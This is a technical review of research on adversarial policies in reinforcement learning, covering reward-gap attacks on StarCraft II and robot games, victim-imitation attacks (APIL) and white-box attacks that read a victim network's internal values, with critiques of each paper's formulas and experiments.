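The central assumption is that changing a well-trained victim's action makes it play worse. If the victim chose the best action in every situation, no change could help it, but a change might do no harm, because several actions can be equally good. For example, a runner can swing its arms in many ways without slowing down. Suppose the adversary can either change 16 unimportant joint commands by 0.1 each, or change one knee command by 0.5 and trip the runner. The harmless change has a larger $l_1$ norm (1.6) than the harmful one (0.5).

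The assumption that the victim plays well is also in tension with the attack, which works only because the victim makes bad choices in some situations. Both can hold if the victim plays well in familiar situations but badly in unfamiliar ones nearby, so that a small push away from a familiar situation is likely to produce a mistake. This is plausible early in training, when the recorded actions still resemble the victim's normal play.

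The assumption that changing the victim's actions hurts it becomes less plausible later in training. The formula compares the victim's new action with the one it took against the current adversary, not with the one it would take against an ordinary opponent. Once the adversary has learned to make the runner stumble, the recorded actions include the stumbles. Changing those actions may help the runner recover, and $L_{ad}$ rewards that change as much as any other. Only the PPO term can then discourage changes that help the victim.

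Among attacks that alter the victim's observations directly, those that aim to reduce its reward can change its actions in much more damaging ways than those that don't. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes an adversary that learns which alterations reduce a fixed victim's reward the most. According to the project's code page, *ATLA robust RL*, earlier strong attacks could make an agent fail to move, whereas the learned adversary could make it move in the opposite direction and collect a large negative reward. Wu and colleagues' adversary cannot edit the victim's inputs, so the gap in harm may differ in size there.

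To find which deviations do the most harm, an attacker needs to estimate how much reward the victim loses from each one. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, observe that a model trained to predict the victim's actions provides information only about those actions, so they instead estimate the victim's value function, which is the reward the victim can expect from each state.

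## Raising the adversary's reward while lowering the victim's, and the StarCraft II attack

An attacker who changes the victim's actions gains nothing unless the change costs the victim reward. Guo and colleagues therefore put the victim's reward directly into the adversary's objective. Their adversary learns to maximise

$$J(\theta)=V^\alpha(s)-V^\nu(s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the adversary's policy network, and $V^\alpha$ and $V^\nu$ are the value functions of the adversary and the victim. The difference between them is the *reward gap*. Guo and colleagues tested the method on the four robot games and on StarCraft II, a strategy game that is far more complicated.

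### When the adversary's own reward is a poor guide

In a zero-sum game, the gap between the adversary's reward and the victim's is twice the adversary's reward, so the same policy maximises both the gap and the adversary's reward. The two objectives can differ only in general-sum games, where shared penalties for a draw or intermediate rewards let one player gain or lose points without an opposite effect on the other.

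The adversary's reward can always be split into two parts:

$$R_\alpha=\tfrac12(R_\alpha-R_\nu)+\tfrac12(R_\alpha+R_\nu).$$

The first part rises when the adversary does better than the victim. The second rises when the two players do well together, and is always zero in a zero-sum game. PPO trained on the adversary's own reward optimizes both parts, while PPO trained on the reward gap optimizes only the first.

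You Shall Not Pass shows how this can change the choice of policy, because a blocker that ends up on the ground gets no reward for stopping the runner. Suppose policy A stops the runner and ends up standing in 40% of games, policy B stops the runner but ends up on the ground in 55%, and the runner finishes in all the other games.

| | Adversary's reward | Victim's reward | Reward gap | Win-or-lose reward |
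|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing block | +1000 | −1000 | +2000 | +1 |
| Fallen block | 0 | −1000 | +1000 | +1 |
| Runner finishes | −1000 | +1000 | −2000 | −1 |
| Average for policy A | −200 | +200 | −400 | −0.2 |
| Average for policy B | −450 | −100 | −350 | +0.1 |

Policy B is the better attack because it stops the runner more often. Policy A scores higher on the adversary's own reward, which is much larger for a standing block. Policy B scores only slightly higher on the reward gap. If policy B succeeded in 53% of games, its average gap would be −410 and policy A would score higher on the reward gap too, even though B would still stop the runner more often.

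The win-or-lose reward also favours policy B, and by a wider margin. Guo and colleagues' criticism applies to an adversary trained on a game's full reward, including any bonuses and intermediate rewards, but not to one trained only to win. This matters for judging the experiments, because Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversaries only for the result of the game.

In the two sumo games, the reward gap distinguishes a draw from a loss, while the adversary's own reward and the win-or-lose reward do not. The gap is +2000 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2000 for a loss, so an adversary that can't win still benefits from keeping the victim from winning.

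### Two value networks with the same input

To maximise the gap, the attacker has to estimate the victim's expected reward. A value network normally takes the agent's own observations as input, but Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see the victim's observations. They get around this by reducing the game to a one-player problem. Once the victim's policy is fixed, the victim's expected reward depends only on the state of the game and the adversary's policy, so the attacker can estimate it from the adversary's side.

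Guo and colleagues train two value networks that both take the adversary's observation $o_{\alpha,t}$ as input. One predicts the adversary's future reward and the other predicts the victim's. For example, the second network can learn from the blocker's observations that a runner leaning far over will probably earn little reward. Its estimate will be less precise than one based on the runner's own, fuller observations.

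For every recorded time step, the two networks give two advantages:

$$A^i_t=r^i_t+\gamma V^i(o_{\alpha,t+1})-V^i(o_{\alpha,t}),\qquad i\in\{\alpha,\nu\}.$$

$A^\alpha_t$ estimates how much the adversary's action helped the adversary, and $A^\nu_t$ estimates how much the same action helped the victim. The attacker wants actions for which $A^\nu_t$ is negative.

The formula needs $r^\nu_t$, the reward that the victim receives at each step. Guo and colleagues consider this realistic because rewards depend on the result of the game and on statistics such as the number of enemies killed, which they say every player can see. This is convincing for the result but less so for intermediate rewards, since a StarCraft player can't normally watch an opponent gather resources on the other side of the map. The developer may also keep the point value of each resource private. If the rewards are hidden,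 Guo and colleagues suggest training the adversary in an environment where they are visible and then using it against the real victim.

### A bound on the change in the reward gap

Guo and colleagues wanted each update to raise the reward gap, or at least not lower it. But an update changes which states the adversary will reach, while the attacker's recordings come from the old policy. They proved a bound on the error of predictions based on those recordings.

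Let $\pi$ be the adversary's old policy and $\pi'$ its new one. Lemma 1 in the paper gives the exact change in the victim's expected reward:

$$V^\nu_{\pi'}(s_0)-V^\nu_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tA^\nu_\pi(s_t,a_{\alpha,t})\Big].$$

The expectation averages the old policy's advantages over games played with the new policy. Each advantage compares one step with what the old value function predicted. Adding up the advantages over a game cancels the intermediate predictions and leaves the difference between the reward the victim received and the reward predicted at the start. Ignoring discounting, a victim with advantages of −10, +5 and −20 in a three-step game ends up 25 points below the prediction.

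The attacker cannot calculate this sum before playing with the new policy. Guo and colleagues therefore replace the states that the new policy would visit with those that the old policy did visit. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy. The approximation is

$$L^\nu_\pi(\pi')=V^\nu_\pi(s_0)+\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_{a_\alpha}\pi'(a_\alpha\mid s)\,A^\nu_\pi(s,a_\alpha).$$

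Theorem 1 limits the error of this approximation:

$$V^\nu_{\pi'}(s_0)\le L^\nu_\pi(\pi')+C_2D,\qquad C_2=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^\nu_\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$D$ is the largest *KL divergence* between the two policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The proof considers the first time the two policies choose different actions. Until then, they visit the same states. If the policies are similar, this will probably happen late, and discounting reduces the importance of whatever follows.

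The argument follows the proof for Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO. TRPO's theorem already provides the corresponding lower bound for the adversary:

$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}(s_0)\ge L^\alpha_\pi(\pi')-C_1D.$$

$C_1$ has the same form as $C_2$, with the adversary's advantages in place of the victim's. Subtracting the victim's upper bound from the adversary's lower bound gives

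$$V^\alpha_{\pi'}-V^\nu_{\pi'}\ \ge\ L^\alpha_\pi(\pi')-L^\nu_\pi(\pi')-(C_1+C_2)D.$$

The paper mistakenly prints $C_1-C_2$ where this formula has $C_1+C_2$. For example, if the adversary's value is at least $10-3$ and the victim's is at most $4+2$, the gap is at least $7-6=1$. Subtracting one error from the other would give a lower bound of $6-(3-2)=5$, which is too high because both errors could reduce the gap at once.

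The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the largest advantages, not on the values. Contrary to a footnote in the supplement, $C_1-C_2$ therefore isn't guaranteed to be positive just because training increases the difference between the two values. In a zero-sum game, the largest advantages are the same size for both players, so $C_1-C_2$ is zero. The printed formula would then have no penalty, which would imply that an update of any size is safe.

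The proof works with $C_1+C_2$. When the new policy equals the old one, $D$ is zero and the right-hand side equals the current reward gap. Any new policy that increases the right-hand side therefore also increases the true gap. Guo and colleagues call this the *monotonic property*.

A shorter way to get this guarantee is to treat $R_\alpha-R_\nu$ as a single reward. Its value function is $V^\alpha-V^\nu$ and its advantage is $A^\alpha-A^\nu$, so TRPO's original theorem applies without any new lemma. The resulting constant is never larger than $C_1+C_2$. This also suggests a simpler attack that runs ordinary PPO on the reward gap with one value network. Guo and colleagues do not report trying it, so we can't determine from their experiments whether the second value network is useful.

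### The clipped victim term

The penalty in the bound is too large to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C_2$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the adversary could change its policy only very slightly in each update. Guo and colleagues replace the penalty first with a limit on the average KL divergence, as TRPO does, and then with PPO's clipping. Neither step uses $C_1$ or $C_2$, so the wrong sign doesn't affect training. But the guarantee doesn't carry over to the clipped method, because clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy can move.

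The final objective is the average, over all recorded steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho_tA^\alpha_t,\ \bar\rho_tA^\alpha_t\big)-\min\big(\rho_tA^\nu_t,\ \bar\rho_tA^\nu_t\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ and $\bar\rho_t$ are PPO's probability ratio before and after clipping, and the first term is PPO's usual objective. The second term is supposed to do the same for the victim's loss, but the minus sign in front of the minimum causes a problem.

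PPO takes the smaller of two estimates so that the adversary gets no extra credit for changing its policy too much. Subtracting the smaller estimate gives the larger of the two possible results, which is the optimistic choice. The pessimistic version would subtract the *maximum*. This table compares the two for $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Victim's advantage | Ratio | Printed term (minus the minimum) | Pessimistic term (minus the maximum) |
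|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| +2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| +2 | 1.5 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

In the first row, the action hurts the victim and the update has made it more likely. PPO's pessimistic term stops rising at 2.4, but the printed term keeps rising as the action becomes more likely. In the second row, the update has wrongly made the same action less likely. PPO would not impose a limit here, but the printed term is stuck at 1.6 and has no gradient, so it does not push the adversary to reverse the change.

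The formula also differs from PPO in a zero-sum game, where $A^\nu_t=-A^\alpha_t$. The two terms then sum to $(\rho_t+\bar\rho_t)A^\alpha_t$. Once the ratio passes the clipping limit, $\bar\rho_t$ stops changing but $\rho_t$ does not, so the gradient halves. In PPO, the gradient would fall to zero if the ratio had moved in the direction that increases the objective. With the pessimistic version, the objective would be exactly twice PPO's.

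This could be an error only in the printed formula, with the code calculating the term correctly. But Gong and colleagues print the same formula in their later paper, so other researchers may have copied it. The practical effect could be small, because every update starts with a ratio of 1, where both versions have the same gradient. They differ only for actions whose probability has changed by more than the clipping limit.

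Apart from this objective, the training loop is close to the baseline's. The adversary plays a batch of games against the frozen victim. The attacker computes both sets of advantages, updates the policy, and then trains both value networks on the new recordings. The extra network and more complicated objective make training take about 1.4 times as long on average. On a server with 32 processors, training took 20 hours instead of 16 in You Shall Not Pass and 32 hours instead of 23 in Kick and Defend.

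### The attack on a StarCraft II agent

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to defeat the opponent before time runs out. The players start in different corners of the map and may play for a long time before their armies meet, whereas a robot wrestler can affect its opponent almost at once.

Guo and colleagues used an existing software platform that reduces the game to 165 *macro-actions*, each combining several of the game's basic commands. These macro-actions cover gathering resources, constructing buildings, producing workers and soldiers, upgrading technology and fighting. Both players controlled the Zerg, one of the game's three species. The platform's developers had needed about two days and more than 3,000 processors to train an agent on a full-size map, so Guo and colleagues used a small map designed for training.

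StarCraft II comes with seven built-in opponents, ranging from amateur to elite, which follow fixed rules. Because these opponents have no neural network to attack, Guo and colleagues trained two agents with PPO. Each won more than 94% of its games against every built-in opponent. They used one as the victim and the other as an ordinary opponent for comparison.

A player received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus intermediate rewards for killing enemies and collecting resources. Guo and colleagues trained each kind of adversary six times. The adversary trained on the reward gap won 98% of games on average, while the baseline won 31%. The baseline did worse than the ordinary opponent, which won a little over half its games against the same victim without any special training.

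Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the intermediate rewards. An adversary can earn points by collecting resources, which has little effect on the victim, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a more successful attack. The game results fit this explanation. In one test, the victim won 18% of its games against a baseline adversary, lost 36% and drew 46%, so the baseline had learned to survive in many games that it didn't win.

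But the 31% comes from a baseline that Guo and colleagues trained on the full StarCraft reward, not on the win-or-lose reward that Gleave and colleagues had proposed. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards, leaving only 1, 0 and −1, and retrained both adversaries, which then each won about 98% of games. They present this as a check that the two methods perform equally well in a zero-sum game, but it is also the closest test of the original attack and shows that the attack works in StarCraft II.

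In this game, the reward gap made training faster but led to the same final win rate as a plain win-or-lose reward. With the intermediate rewards included, the new method levelled off after about 0.8 million training iterations, compared with about 1.6 million when the only reward was for the result. Intermediate rewards seem to help the adversary learn how to play, and subtracting the victim's reward keeps the adversary from pursuing those rewards for their own sake.

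Gong and colleagues reran the reward-gap attack with five random seeds and won 96% of games, so the high win rate is reproducible. But they used the same victim, whose good record against built-in opponents doesn't show that it was hard to beat. Both groups found that the victim still lost most games when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary may therefore win mostly because it is a strong player trained against one particular opponent, rather than because seeing it confuses the victim.

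### Smaller gains in the robot games

In the robot games, Guo and colleagues trained each adversary for 35 million iterations and again ran each experiment six times. The first results column below gives the average improvement over the baseline across the six runs. The other two give the non-loss rate (the share of games won or drawn) of the best adversary each method produced.

| Game | Average improvement | Best reward-gap adversary | Best baseline adversary |
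|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 8.2 points in win rate | 91% | 83% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 24.1 points in win rate | 89% | 84% |
| Sumo Humans | 14.6 points in win rate | 94% | 93% |
| Sumo Ants | 37.5 points in non-loss rate | 89% | 61% |
| StarCraft II | 56.9 points in win rate | 98% | 64% |

All five average improvements were statistically significant at the 1% level. The average improvement for StarCraft is smaller than the 67-point gap between 98% and 31%, probably because Guo and colleagues took those two win rates from the peaks of the average training curves but calculated the improvement separately for each run.

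In You Shall Not Pass, the new method was 24 points better on average, but its best adversary was only 5 points better than the baseline's. The last two columns are also win rates here, because this game has no draws. The best baseline adversary won 84% of games, close to the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the best of their five. The reward gap appears to make a good result more likely in any single run. An attacker who can do six runs and keep the best adversary gains much less from it.

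Guo and colleagues' choice of victims may also have favoured their method. Where several trained agents were available, they trained an adversary with the baseline attack, tested it against each agent, and picked the agent that beat it most often. They wanted a strong victim, but this procedure also selects for resistance to the baseline. A new method could look better partly because the victims weren't selected for resistance to it. The problem doesn't arise in You Shall Not Pass, which has only one runner.

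Gong and colleagues reran the method against the same victims and obtained win rates of 76% in Kick and Defend, 66% in You Shall Not Pass and 43% in Sumo Humans. They did not rerun the original baseline, so their results can't confirm the size of the improvement.

Guo and colleagues also tested a slightly less predictable victim. In Kick and Defend, the kicker chose one of two trained policies at random before each game. The adversary still won about 80% of games. The victim remained frozen, because neither the policies nor the chance of choosing each one changed, but the adversary could find behaviour that worked against both policies without knowing in advance which one it would face.

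### Forcing draws in Sumo Ants

The adversary trained on the reward gap rarely won in Sumo Ants, but it avoided losing in about 88% of games. It did this by jumping out of the ring without touching its opponent, which counts as a draw under the no-contact rule that Guo and colleagues kept. The baseline adversary stayed still instead.

The difference comes from the reward. The reward gap is 2000 points higher for a draw than for a loss, and jumping is an easy way to force a draw, while the baseline gains nothing from one.

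Guo and colleagues describe this as exploiting an unfair rule when the adversary has little influence over the victim's decisions. Hiding the adversary from the victim made almost no difference, which supports that description. The adversary does stop the victim from winning, which could matter if the victim needed wins to earn money or a ranking. But the weakness is in the rules rather than in the victim's policy, since an ant can jump out of the ring against any opponent. Gleave and colleagues had removed the no-contact rule from their version of the game, so the 88% can't be compared with their results in Sumo Ants.

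### Removing parts of the method

Guo and colleagues trained an adversary to lower the victim's reward and ignore its own by keeping only the second term of their clipped objective. In the robot games, this adversary won less often than one trained with the full method, but it was generally good at keeping the victim from winning. In both sumo games, it limited the victim's wins about as well as the fully trained adversary or better.

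In StarCraft II, the same adversary never won or drew a game. Guo and colleagues explain that it starts too far from the victim to interfere, and that by the time it has crossed the map, the victim has built an army that can defeat it. An adversary also trained to raise its own reward first learns to gather resources and build an army, and can then attack successfully. *CuDA2* (2024), which trains attackers inside cooperative teams, similarly reports that attackers rewarded only for lowering the victims' reward learn slowly because they struggle to connect their actions with that reward.

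Distance alone can't explain the failure in StarCraft II. When Guo and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards, the adversary still learned to win 98% of games, even though it received nothing for building an economy or an army. Without those rewards, lowering the victim's reward meant the same thing as winning. So either the victim's intermediate rewards contributed to the failure, or something went wrong in the optimisation.

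The adversary may have learned to lose quickly. The victim collects resources for as long as the game continues. Suppose it earns 0.2 points a minute from them and 1 point for winning. A victim that wins after two minutes receives 1.4 points, while one that draws after fifteen minutes receives 3. An adversary trained only to lower this total would do better by losing quickly. These numbers are invented, and Guo and colleagues do not report how long the games lasted, but the example shows that lowering the victim's reward and beating the victim can be different goals.

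The clipped objective could also be responsible. Removing the adversary's term leaves only the victim term, which, as printed, doesn't limit policy changes that improve the objective. A single update could then change the policy too much. This can't be the full explanation, because the robot-game adversaries learned with the same term, but training in StarCraft II may have been less stable.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the monotonic property matters. They kept the TRPO objective for the adversary's reward but subtracted a direct neural-network estimate of the victim's value, without the bound that limits its change. The modified attack's win rates fell sharply in all five games. It did worse than the baseline in every game except You Shall Not Pass, and in StarCraft II it never won or drew.

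They conclude that the guarantee is essential, especially in complicated games. But the full method uses clipping, so it has no strict guarantee either. The results suggest only that subtracting the victim's value without controlling the size of the update can ruin training, much as Schulman and colleagues saw when they removed the clipping from ordinary PPO.

The relative weight of the two terms mattered much less. Guo and colleagues multiplied the victim term by values between 1 and 4 and saw only minor changes, so they gave both terms equal weight. In the You Shall Not Pass example, policy B remains the better choice for any weight above about 0.83, which covers every value they tried.

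### The reviewer's objection to the baseline

The supplement contains a reviewer's comment on the paper and the authors' reply, apparently left in by mistake. The reviewer argues that Guo and colleagues misunderstood the earlier attack by Gleave and colleagues, who wanted an adversary that harms a particular victim. Rewarding the adversary for winning was a way to do this in games that are close to zero-sum. The reviewer says a fairer baseline in StarCraft II, where the players' rewards are less closely opposed, would train the adversary to lower the victim's reward.

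Guo and colleagues reply that they tried this, and that it sometimes works but doesn't outperform their method and fails completely in StarCraft II. This only partly answers the reviewer, because the team tested the victim term from their own objective, with its unusual clipping, rather than ordinary PPO trained on the negative of the victim's reward. In their test without intermediate rewards, a baseline with a more suitable reward did as well as the new method, which also supports the reviewer's general point.

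The reviewer's second concern is that an adversary trained only to harm the victim may be unrealistic. For example, an adversarial car would crash into the victim without regard for its own safety. Guo and colleagues agree, and point out that their objective also includes the adversary's own reward. This only partly addresses the concern. If each car loses 1000 points in a crash and earns 1000 for a safe journey, the difference between their rewards is zero in both cases, so the adversary has no reason to prefer the safe journey. It would prefer the safe journey if the victim's reward had a weight below 1, but Guo and colleagues tried only weights of 1 or more.

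## Imitating the victim or reading its network

Guo and colleagues estimate the victim's expected reward during training, but their finished adversary acts only on its own observations. In 2022, two research groups gave the adversary an additional input during play. Bui and colleagues added a prediction of the victim's next action from a network that learns to imitate the victim. Casper, Killian and colleagues, in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, let the adversary read values directly from the victim's network.

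The victim's action probabilities and its network's internal values give the adversary new information only if the victim has memory or observes something that the adversary cannot. Otherwise, they depend only on the state $s$ that both players see, and can be written as $m(s)$. A policy that uses both $s$ and $m(s)$ is then still a function of $s$ alone, so an adversary without the extra input could in principle learn the same behaviour. But it would have to learn the relevant parts of $m$ from the results of its games. The extra input can make this unnecessary, and may help the adversary find a better policy in a limited number of games.

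### Training the imitator

Bui and colleagues call their method *adversarial policy imitation learning* (APIL). It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The imitator $\tilde\pi$ chooses actions, and a *discriminator* $D$ tries to distinguish them from the victim's real actions. The objective is

$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\min_D\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log D(s_t,\tilde a_t)\Big]+\mathbb E_{\pi_\nu}\Big[\sum_t\log\big(1-D(s_t,a_{\nu,t})\big)\Big]-\lambda H(\tilde\pi),$$

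where $\tilde a_t$ is the imitator's action, $a_{\nu,t}$ is the victim's, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how random the imitator's choices are. $D$ is high for actions that look like the victim's, so the imitator earns $\log D$ at each step for looking like the victim.

The signs in this formula are probably wrong. In GAIL, the discriminator normally maximises the sum and the imitator minimises it, which leads to $D=\tfrac12$ when the two sets of actions are indistinguishable. With the roles swapped, the discriminator's best output is always as close as possible to 0 or 1, and the entropy term discourages randomness instead of encouraging it. The code may use the usual signs.

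GAIL needs many examples of the victim's behaviour, and few are available early in training. Bui and colleagues therefore propose an enhanced version, E-APIL, whose imitator also tries to lower the adversary's expected reward. They subtract the adversary's value $V^\alpha$ from the objective, which changes the imitator's reward at each step to

$$\eta_t=\log D(s_t,\tilde a_t)-r_{\alpha,t}.$$

The imitator is then supposed to become a stronger version of the victim, which conflicts with predicting the victim accurately. Suppose, for example, that the victim usually makes a mistake in some position, giving the adversary a reward of 1, while a better action by the victim would give the adversary −1.

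| Imitator's action | $D$ | Reward in APIL | Reward in E-APIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's usual mistake | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| The better action | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |

When the victim makes a mistake, APIL's imitator learns to predict it, but E-APIL adds a term that trains the imitator to predict the better action instead. An adversary gains most from knowing when the victim will make a mistake, so the extra term could remove the most useful predictions. E-APIL's formula has no coefficient to balance this term against imitation, so their relative weight depends on the scale of the game's rewards.

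The adversary receives the imitator's action along with the state, and learns to maximise the reward gap:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_{\alpha,t}-r_{\nu,t})\Big],\qquad a_{\alpha,t}\sim\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s_t,\tilde a_t).$$

Bui and colleagues use the gap as a single reward and train on it with ordinary PPO. This is simpler than Guo and colleagues' two clipped terms and avoids the problem with the sign of the victim term.

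### Two learners that change each other's data

The imitator's training data change whenever the adversary does, as with Wu and colleagues' victim model. In APIL, the imitator's predictions are also part of the adversary's input, so when the imitator changes, the adversary may act differently even if the adversary's weights stay the same.

Bui and colleagues prove a bound on how much a change in the adversary can harm the imitator. Suppose that the imitator trained on games against the adversary policy $\pi_\alpha$, but the final adversary uses $\pi_\alpha^*$. The imitator's objective then differs from the best value it could reach against $\pi_\alpha^*$ by at most

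$$2K\max_s\sqrt{D_{KL}\big(\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)},\qquad K=\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\ln2}\,\big(r_{\max}-\log D^L-\log(1-D^U)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $D^L$ and $D^U$ are the lowest and highest values the discriminator can produce. The proof starts from a single time step. If the adversary's action probabilities change only slightly, so do the probabilities of the next state. These effects add up over the game, but discounting limits their total. A standard inequality then expresses the result in terms of KL divergence. As the adversary converges to $\pi_\alpha^*$, the bound shrinks to zero.

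The bound is too loose to be very informative about actual training. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discriminator that stays between 0.1 and 0.9, $2K$ is about 131,000. A KL divergence of only 0.0001 would then allow an error of about 1,300, although the objective, excluding the entropy term, can vary by only about 640.

The theorem also assumes that the adversary becomes stable, which is the harder part to prove. It treats the adversary's policy as depending only on the state, so it omits the influence of the imitator's predictions on the adversary. The theorem shows only that the imitator becomes stable if the adversary does, although Bui and colleagues say their results show that the learning algorithm converges.

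The detailed algorithm also departs from the theory. In theory, the imitator should play games against the adversary in the victim's place, so that its reward reflects the results of its own actions. In the printed algorithm, each time step works as follows:

1. The victim and the imitator each choose an action for the current state.
2. The adversary observes the state and the imitator's action, and chooses its own action.
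3. The simulator carries out the actions of the adversary and the real victim.
4. The algorithm records the imitator's action but never carries it out.

The imitator can affect the game only through the adversary's input, so the extra term in E-APIL rewards the imitator for predictions that lead the adversary to lose. If the code follows the printed algorithm, this term does not train a stronger version of the victim.

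### Results in the four robot games

Bui and colleagues trained each adversary for 35 million steps and tested it in 1,000 games. Each cell gives the win rate followed by the non-loss rate.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | APIL | E-APIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% / 29% | 48% / 49% | 80% / 80% | 85% / 86% | 89% / 90% |
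| You Shall Not Pass | 38% / 38% | 56% / 56% | 68% / 68% | 58% / 58% | 67% / 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% / 7% | 22% / 61% | 36% / 77% | 73% / 88% | 72% / 87% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% / 56% | 10% / 41% | 2% / 81% | 2% / 81% | 3% / 80% |

The clearest improvement was in Sumo Humans, where both new adversaries won about twice as often as the reward-gap adversary. They knelt on both knees and dodged the victim's attacks. In Sumo Ants, all the reward-gap methods forced draws and almost never won.

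The smaller differences are hard to interpret because Bui and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs. In each of the four games, the best of Guo and colleagues' own six adversaries had a higher non-loss rate than E-APIL. Picking the best run favours the older method, but a gap of five or ten points in the table could easily come from the choice of run.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in Sumo Humans comes from the imitator. APIL differs from Guo and colleagues' attack by adding the imitator's predictions and by replacing the two clipped terms with a single reward. Bui and colleagues do not report results for an adversary with the single reward and no imitator, which would have separated the two effects.

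They tested the imitator's contribution by blinding the finished adversaries, setting the part of each adversary's observation that describes the victim to zero. These are the win rates in two of the games:

| Adversary | You Shall Not Pass, normal | You Shall Not Pass, blinded | Sumo Humans, normal | Sumo Humans, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 38% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Gleave and colleagues' attack | 56% | 48% | 22% | 0% |
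| Guo and colleagues' attack | 68% | 65% | 36% | 1% |
| APIL | 58% | 62% | 73% | 69% |
| E-APIL | 67% | 68% | 72% | 66% |

In You Shall Not Pass, none of the attacks lost much, which makes sense if the adversary wins by lying on the floor regardless of what the runner does. In Sumo Humans, only the two adversaries with an imitator kept winning. Bui and colleagues conclude that the imitator's predictions made up for the missing observations. This is plausible because the imitator still received the full state, and the 17 motor commands it predicts can reveal a lot about the victim's posture.

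But these adversaries would produce the same result if they had learned a stable way of kneeling that does not depend on the victim. Replacing the predictions with random numbers would have distinguished the two explanations. Bui and colleagues also give no figures for how accurately the imitator predicts the victim's actions. For all five adversaries, the Kick and Defend results with and without blinding are identical to the percentage point, so they were probably copied from one table to the other by mistake.

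### Predicting opponents in team games and poker

*Mimicking To Dominate* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, allows a cleaner comparison. Its method trains a team of agents against fixed opponents whose actions are hidden. Each agent sees only nearby opponents, so the imitator predicts their positions and condition at the next step instead of their actions. An agent first draws a tentative action, obtains a prediction based on it, and then chooses its real action with the prediction as an additional input.

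The researchers compared this method with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams that makes no such predictions. In a StarCraft benchmark, average win rates rose from 34% to 63%, 39% to 61% and 33% to 41% for the three species. They also rose from 84% to 99% in simulated football and from 43% to 56% in a gold-mining game. Predictions seem to help an agent learn to beat a fixed opponent. However, the opponents were scripted players, not trained networks, so the improvement may come from better ordinary play rather than from confusing the opponent.

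The closest recent work comes from poker, where an agent may not know which opponent it is facing. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains one network both to predict an opponent's actions and to choose its own. Its input includes how often the opponent has folded, called or raised in five kinds of situation. Unlike in APIL, the predictions do not feed directly into the agent's decisions, but the two tasks share most of the network. The agent first learns to predict opponents while playing a Nash equilibrium, then learns to move towards the best response, departing further from equilibrium against weaker opponents.

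Caen and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, against twelve new opponents. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) more per hand than the equilibrium strategy. The gain was 0.821 against one extremely aggressive opponent, and without that opponent the average falls to 0.041. The agent did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four of the twelve opponents, all of them relatively hard to exploit.

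*AlphaExploitem* (2026) similarly reports large gains against several types of hand-written poker opponents. These agents adapt to a new opponent during play, whereas APIL has to train a new adversary for each victim. Their opponents are also easier to model than a real player might be. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that a real opponent may keep changing its policy and may be modelling the agent in return. A frozen victim does neither, so it is a good target for this approach.

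### Reading the victim's internal values

Casper and colleagues assume *white-box* access, so the attacker can read the victim's network while it plays. Attacks on image classifiers use this access to calculate gradients. Here, the adversary simply receives a list of internal values, $m_t$, as part of its observation and trains with PPO as usual. The list can include three kinds of values:

- The victim's probability for each possible action, which indicates what it is likely to do next.
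- The victim's own value estimate. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's value is roughly the negative of the victim's, so this gives the adversary's value network a useful starting point.
- The activations in the last hidden layer of the victim's network, from which the network calculates both the action probabilities and the value.

In the baseline, early moves get little credit until the value network has learned from some wins. The victim's value estimate could help with this. But the victim learned to make that estimate against ordinary opponents, so the estimate may still be high when an adversary is about to make the victim fail, and the adversary has to learn to correct it.

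The researchers tested the attack in Google Research Football, in which each agent controls a team of eleven players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted opponent and then against another trained agent. They then trained four kinds of adversary for another 50 million steps. One was black-box, and the other three received the victim's action probabilities and value, its activations, or all of these.

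All three white-box adversaries learned faster than the black-box adversary and finished with higher scores. The two that received the activations performed best, matching after 5 million steps what the black-box adversary achieved after 50 million. The one-sided p-values for the comparison with the black-box adversary were 0.006 for the adversary given the action probabilities and value, 0.00001 for the one given the activations, and 0.00002 for the one given all of these. Casper and colleagues show the final scores only as curves, so the size of the final advantage can be read only approximately.

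The victim's activations may help mainly by showing the adversary what is happening in the game, rather than by revealing the victim's weaknesses. The players observe the game as stacks of small images, and an untrained adversary has to learn to find the ball and the players in them. The victim's network already does this, so its activations would be a useful summary of the game for any player. Casper and colleagues do not report giving an adversary the activations of a different trained agent. If those worked equally well, the improvement would come mostly from help in interpreting the images.

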